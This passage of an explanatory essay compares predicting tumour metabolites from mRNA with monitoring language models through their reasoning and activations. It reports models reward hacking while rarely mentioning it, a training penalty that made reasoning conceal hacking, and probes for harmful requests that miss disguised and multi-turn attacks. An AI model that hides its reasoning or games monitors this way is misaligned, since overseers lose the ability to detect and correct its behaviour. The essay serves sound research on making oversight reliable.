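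The evidence for detection itself is limited, because no false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent, and the percentages exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong steering often causes. More worryingly, steering also made Qwen agree to other strange claims. At one of the layers with the clearest results, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an insertion in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it reported insertions in itself most often relative to these controls. The remaining effect at those layers is probably real, but smaller than the raw detection rates suggest.

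The activations contained evidence of the insertion even when the text did not. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, the logit lens showed that the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an insertion. Later layers then suppressed it. For the planted secrets, by contrast, text was the better source of evidence.

These results also may not apply to ordinary internal states. Grant and colleagues found that a steering vector can push activations outside their normal range, and the models may be responding to that. Detecting an abnormality wouldn't necessarily help a model report its beliefs or desires when nobody has interfered with it.

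### How often written reasoning mentions an influence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text contains far more detail than a yes or no, and researchers often use it to infer why a model did something. The reasoning also influences the answer, since later tokens depend on it. But the answer can also depend on computations that the model never put into words.

Researchers can test whether the reasoning mentions a particular influence by controlling that influence. They ask a question with and without a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If a model switches on 20 questions and mentions the hint in 5 of them, it discloses the hint 25 per cent of the time. The rate would be a little higher if some of the switches happened by chance, because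 the hint didn't cause those and they should be left out of the count.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of how often models mention the hints they use in their written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time.

At these rates, a mention is much more informative than its absence. Suppose a hint influences 200 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases and never in the others. Every answer with a mention was then influenced by the hint, but so were 150 of the 950 answers without one. The probability that the hint influenced an answer without a mention is therefore 16 per cent, only slightly less than the 20 per cent we would have guessed without reading any reasoning.

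Hints may be an unusually hard case, because a model can pick up an answer from a hint in a single step without needing to write about it. For a long calculation or a plan with many stages, the model may have to write down intermediate results in some form to succeed. The low rates for hints therefore don't show that reasoning text would usually omit a complicated plan.

However, Anthropic also tested models on tasks with a deliberate flaw, where choosing a wrong answer earned a reward in training. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tests they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. This behaviour, called reward hacking, is the kind that developers would want to find by reading the reasoning.

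Both of those models are now old, and newer ones may not be easier to read. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The more freely a model can choose what to write in its reasoning, the less the text has to reflect how it reached its answer. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

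### A penalty that changed the reasoning

Training can also change the reasoning text directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

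Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start of training, and that hacks rose by 26 per cent, as signs of hacking did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10 per cent, much less than the frequency of the words did. The two measures could differ this much if the model still mentioned most hacks but wrote less about each one.

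Suppose a developer had estimated the number of hacks from the reasoning alone. At the start, the reasoning mentioned 88.8 per cent of them. Applying the same rate to the 80 hacks mentioned at the end gives 80/0.888, or about 90 hacks. The developer would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth when it had risen by a quarter.

In the terms used for mRNA and metabolites, the hacking is the hidden layer $Z$ and the reasoning is the correlate $X$. The developer's estimate relies on $Z$ causing $X$ in a stable way. The penalty intervened on $X$ by rewarding the model for writing less about hacking, whether or not it hacked less. That changed $P(X \mid Z)$, which a correction for label shift assumes will stay the same. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by keeping only cells with low LDHA mRNA and assuming that they produced little lactate, when some might make more enzyme from each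 mRNA molecule.

Google could see the change only because it could also check the solutions for hacking. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement.

A similar run supports the idea that the penalty was responsible. In that run, the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, and the amount of writing about hacking stayed roughly constant. Hacking itself may have increased for another reason, because models often get better at exploiting flaws in their tasks as training continues. The runs were also small, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

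Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not fully protect it, since *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising only the final output can also change the reasoning. Training a model against any detector of an internal state, including a probe on its activations, can likewise make the detector less accurate without removing what it was meant to detect.

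## Using predictions where the hidden layer cannot be checked

Cancer researchers have used predicted metabolites to draw conclusions about thousands of tumours whose metabolites nobody measured. Google uses probes to look for dangerous requests sent to Gemini, its main language model. In both cases the prediction replaces the measurement, so errors can easily go unnoticed.

### Claims about unmeasured tumours

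The Cancer Genome Atlas has mRNA and mutation data for its tumours but no general metabolite data. Xie and colleagues used UnitedMet to predict metabolites for 606 of the atlas's kidney-cancer samples, then compared tumours with and without mutations in 14 genes. They considered only the 59 metabolites that UnitedMet had predicted well in at least three of their four cohorts with measured metabolites.

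Mutations in BAP1, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, were associated with 38 of these metabolites, more than mutations in any other gene. The mutated tumours had lower predicted levels of citrate, fumarate and malate, all part of the citric acid cycle. Xie and colleagues found similar differences in two cohorts with measured metabolites. This is evidence for the claim, but both cohorts were also part of UnitedMet's training data, so we would expect some agreement. Together, the cohorts have only 121 samples. If about 10 per cent of patients have the mutation, as in the Atlas, they contain roughly a dozen mutated tumours.

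The claim about flux has weaker support. Using isotope-tracing data from other patients, UnitedMet predicted that BAP1-mutated tumours send more carbon from glucose into the citric acid cycle. The paper describes these tumours as highly oxidative but reports no tracing measurements that compare tumours with and without the mutation. It cites earlier measurements in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) with inherited BAP1 mutations, where the cycle was less active. Fibroblasts aren't kidney tumours, so those measurements don't refute the prediction, but they are a good reason to test it. Xie and colleagues suggest doing so by giving patients labelled glutamine.

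The small p-values are weaker evidence than they look. UnitedMet predicts these tumours' metabolite levels from their mRNA, so a difference in predicted malate is a difference in some combination of mRNA levels. If a mutation changes the activity of many genes, many such combinations will differ between the groups, including ones unrelated to malate. The 38 metabolites also aren't 38 separate findings, because UnitedMet builds all its predictions from a limited number of shared factors.

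Xie and colleagues made several other claims in the same way:

| Claim | Evidence apart from the prediction |
|---|---|
| BAP1-mutated kidney tumours have less citrate, fumarate and malate | Similar differences in measured metabolites, but from training cohorts |
| BAP1-mutated kidney tumours send more glucose carbon into the citric acid cycle | No direct measurement, and fibroblast data that seem to disagree |
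| EGFR-mutated lung tumours send less glucose carbon into the cycle | An earlier study of lung cancer cell lines, which did not supply the training data |
| Kidney metastases send more glucose carbon into the cycle than primary tumours | An earlier tracing study, which also supplied the training data |
| Kidney cancers with a more active cycle progress sooner on the drug sunitinib | Measured patient outcomes, but only predicted metabolism |

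The paper also reports validating its claim about metastases in a second set of clinical trials. But the metabolic data from those trials are predicted from mRNA too, so the validation shows only that the mRNA pattern recurs.

The survival result comes from the IMmotion151 trial, not from the Atlas. Among patients on sunitinib, those with high predicted labelling of succinate or malate got worse sooner ($p = 4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$). Predicted labelling of citrate was not associated with progression ($p = 0.69$), although it should reflect the entry of glucose carbon into the cycle more directly than the other two. The same was true of all three in patients on atezolizumab and bevacizumab. Xie and colleagues connect the result with drugs that block blood vessel growth, but bevacizumab does that as well. The trial does show that an mRNA pattern is associated with faster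 progression on sunitinib, and doctors might be able to use that pattern even if the metabolic explanation is wrong.

*Prediction of Metabolic Profiles from Transcriptomics Data in Human Cancer Cell Lines* goes further from its training data by applying a network trained on cell lines to 14 cancers in the Atlas. High predicted kynurenic acid was associated with poorer survival in lung adenocarcinoma ($p = 6.9 \times 10^{-8}$), high predicted acetylcarnitine with better survival in kidney cancer, and high predicted phosphocreatine with poorer survival in melanoma. The paper does not compare these predictions with metabolites measured in the same kinds of tumour. It cites related findings, such as altered acetylcarnitine in the urine of people with kidney cancer, which is fairly indirect evidence about the tumours.

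These predictions are also made for tumours that contain immune cells and blood vessels, which the cell lines lacked. An immune gene that is active in a tumour's T cells will affect the predicted metabolites as though it were active in the cancer cells. Phosphocreatine correlates strongly with the gene SLC6A8 in the cell lines, so its association with survival in melanoma may largely reflect the activity of that one gene.

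### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model instead might double the cost of running the system. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as that second model.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The long prompts were mostly computer code, and some had a harmful request inserted. The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, which works badly on such long prompts. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about 0.001 in one of 900,000.

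Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because every token is another chance for one. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, about 59 per cent of harmless 900,000-token prompts would cause one. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

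| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
| A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82% | 21% | 39% |
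| Selected probe | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but it increased training compute 22-fold. Repeating the training 100 times and keeping the best run helped much less than changing the design.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the user begins with innocent questions and gradually moves on to harmful ones. The harm may be spread over several messages, with no run of ten tokens that looks especially bad. The training data also contained only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. The probe flagged 11.5 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. All the percentages reported for that test are multiples of 1/61, so it apparently used only 61 conversations, and the true rate could easily be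 6 or 20 per cent.

To disguise the attacks, Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of these attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers don't claim to have solved this problem, and they say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

All these error rates come from prompts with known labels. In real traffic, the harmful requests that a probe misses can't be distinguished from harmless ones unless someone checks them another way.

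### Why good ranking is not enough

An operator has to choose a threshold to act on a detector's scores, and AUROC doesn't show how well the detector works at that threshold. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first detector's scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves with equal spread. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, it catches 50 per cent of harmful ones. The second scores 90 per cent of harmful cases above every harmless case and scores the rest no differently from harmless ones. With a threshold that also flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, it catches about 90 per cent of harmful ones.

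How many alarms are correct also depends on how common harmful cases are. If the detector catches a share $s$ of harmful cases and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, and a share $p$ of all cases are harmful, then the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

For a detector with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$:

| Harmful cases | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
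| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, as in the first row, but harmful cases are usually much rarer in real use.

Kramár and colleagues took this into account by counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold. Their selected probe still flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user, but reasonable if an alarm only sent the request to a second check that uses more compute.

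### Thresholds on new data

A threshold can also stop working when the data change, even if the ranking stays good. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept nearly the same AUROC on distilled successors of the models they were trained on. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42 per cent on the base models.

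The same probes flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, so their false-alarm rate depends heavily on who uses the system. Suppose a probe flags 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 35 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If 1 per cent of harmless requests sound dangerous, the probe flags 2.3 per cent of all harmless requests. On a service for security researchers, where 20 per cent might sound dangerous, it flags 8.6 per cent.

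The share of attacks missed can change even more between datasets. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in one dataset, XSTest. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another, OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores.

Other detectors have had similar problems. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10 per cent produced them in 14 of 75 test cases (18.67 per cent). If the test data had come from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, the chance of such a high rate would have been about 0.2 per cent. Researchers often set thresholds using curated harmless instructions, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) notes that these can differ a lot from what real users write.

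UnitedMet predicts ranks within a cohort, so its predictions have no fixed threshold. A tumour that ranks near the top for lactate in one hospital's collection could rank in the middle of another's if the second hospital's patients have more advanced disease. Xie and colleagues split the trial patients into "high" and "low" groups at the median, which is fine for comparing groups, but a doctor with one new patient could not apply the same split without a comparable cohort.

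### Abstaining when the predictor is uncertain

One remedy is to make no prediction in doubtful cases. UnitedMet's users can discard the metabolites with the most uncertain predictions. Kramár and colleagues similarly accepted a probe's answer only when its score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8 per cent of cases went to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every case still had a lower error than Gemini alone.

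Abstaining helps only if the predictor's uncertainty is high when it is wrong. The simple averaging probe scores a harmful request in a very long prompt close to harmless code. If that score falls below the lower threshold, the system accepts the request without sending it to Gemini. Likewise, if a drug blocks an enzyme without changing any mRNA levels, UnitedMet's uncertainty estimate will not change.

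Discarding cases can also bias the remaining sample. If the most uncertain predictions come mostly from rare tumour types, an average over the rest mainly describes the common types rather than the whole cohort.

### Recalibrating on local data

*SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for hidden triggers in language models, recommends recalibrating the detector's threshold on representative traffic from wherever it will be used. Its signal remained useful on several kinds of text, but the scores of harmless inputs varied between them. Tsatsos also recommends recalibrating on each new dataset.

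This takes more data than one might expect. Suppose we collect $n$ independent harmless cases and set the threshold at their highest score. The probability that more than a share $f$ of all harmless cases would exceed that threshold is at most $(1-f)^n$, because all $n$ of ours would have to avoid exceeding it by luck. To keep this probability under 5 per cent, we need 29 cases for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 59 for a rate of 5 per cent, and about 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the same minimums for the first two rates, and one of its datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for either.

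Harmless requests are plentiful enough for an operator to set a new threshold that controls false alarms, but without confirmed attacks, which are scarce, the operator can't tell how many attacks it misses. Recalibration also can't fix a probe that ranks prompts poorly. One of Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC of 0.702 on OR-Bench. If its scores for harmless and toxic prompts followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless prompts would catch about 6 per cent of the toxic ones.

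Local metabolite data requires new tissue frozen quickly enough to measure. This is possible in a new clinical trial, but usually not for archived tumours.

### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for cases where predictions are plentiful and measurements are scarce. To estimate an average, it takes the mean prediction over a large unmeasured sample and corrects it with the mean error in a small measured one. With $N$ unmeasured cases $\tilde X_i$ and $n$ measured ones,

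$$\hat\theta = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(Z_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 sessions of a coding agent for reward hacking, and the average score is 0.30. Experts then examine 100 randomly chosen sessions in detail, recording 1 for each session with hacking and 0 for the others. In these 100 sessions, the experts' results average 0.05 lower than the monitor's scores. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so about a quarter of sessions involve hacking.

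The 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the errors and 0.4 for the scores, the estimate is 0.25 ± 0.04. Using only the 100 sessions that the experts examined, the margin would be about ± 0.085. Scoring another million sessions would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from those 100.

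Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data for which they had the measurements. The method needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and 21 labelled plots instead of 35 to show that part of the Amazon had lost its forest. Treating the predictions as measurements gave a narrow interval that missed the true value in every application.

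Poor predictions can make the result less precise than the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives predictions less weight when they are less informative. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with this weighting, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the true values is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of measured cases. This threshold is 0.10 with 100 measured cases and 0.35 with ten.

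The method allows an inaccurate predictor, but the measured cases must come from the same population as the unmeasured ones and must not be part of the predictor's training data. Song and colleagues describe both assumptions as largely untestable from the data. A predictor makes smaller errors on its own training cases, so a correction calculated from them will be too small. A simple correction of UnitedMet's results for the Atlas is therefore not possible, because the kidney cohorts with measured metabolites were used to train UnitedMet and come from different populations than the Atlas.

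Comparing groups takes even more care, because the prediction error can differ between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average predicted malate rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.40 in BAP1-mutated tumours and 0.52 in the others. If the true ranks are 0.08 higher than predicted in the mutated tumours and equal to the predictions in the others, the real difference is 0.04, not 0.12. Researchers would need to measure malate in enough tumours from both groups to discover this.

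For AI systems, the easiest mistake is to examine only the sessions the monitor flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. An operator could examine one in ten flagged sessions and one in a thousand unflagged ones, as long as the correction gives each unflagged session 100 times the weight of a flagged one.

Rare behaviour remains difficult to measure. If one session in a thousand involves sabotage, a random sample of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The method also corrects only the average. It can show that the monitor's scores are 0.05 too high overall, but not which sessions the monitor got wrong.

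### Why old corrections fail after an intervention

Suppose the developer trains the coding agent further, with a penalty on its written reasoning like the one in Google's training run. The monitor's average score drops to 0.20. The developer applies the old correction, gets 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and concludes that hacking has become less common. But the agent may be hacking in 35 per cent of sessions and writing about it less. The correct adjustment would then be +0.15, which the developer could not have learned from the 100 old sessions.

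More old measurements would make this problem worse in one respect, by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong answer. A correction based on old measurements would fail in the same way for a drug that blocks an enzyme without changing the enzyme's mRNA.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to label shift, and to covariate shift of a known size. With the label-shift version, they used labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. But both versions rely on some relation between $X$ and $Z$ staying the same, and an intervention can change that relation.

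The safest solution is to measure a new random sample after every significant intervention. For tumours, this means taking and freezing new biopsies. For a coding agent, experts can check whether the code from new sessions really solves the task. They have no comparable way to check for strategic deception, so there may be no trustworthy measurements to calculate a correction from.
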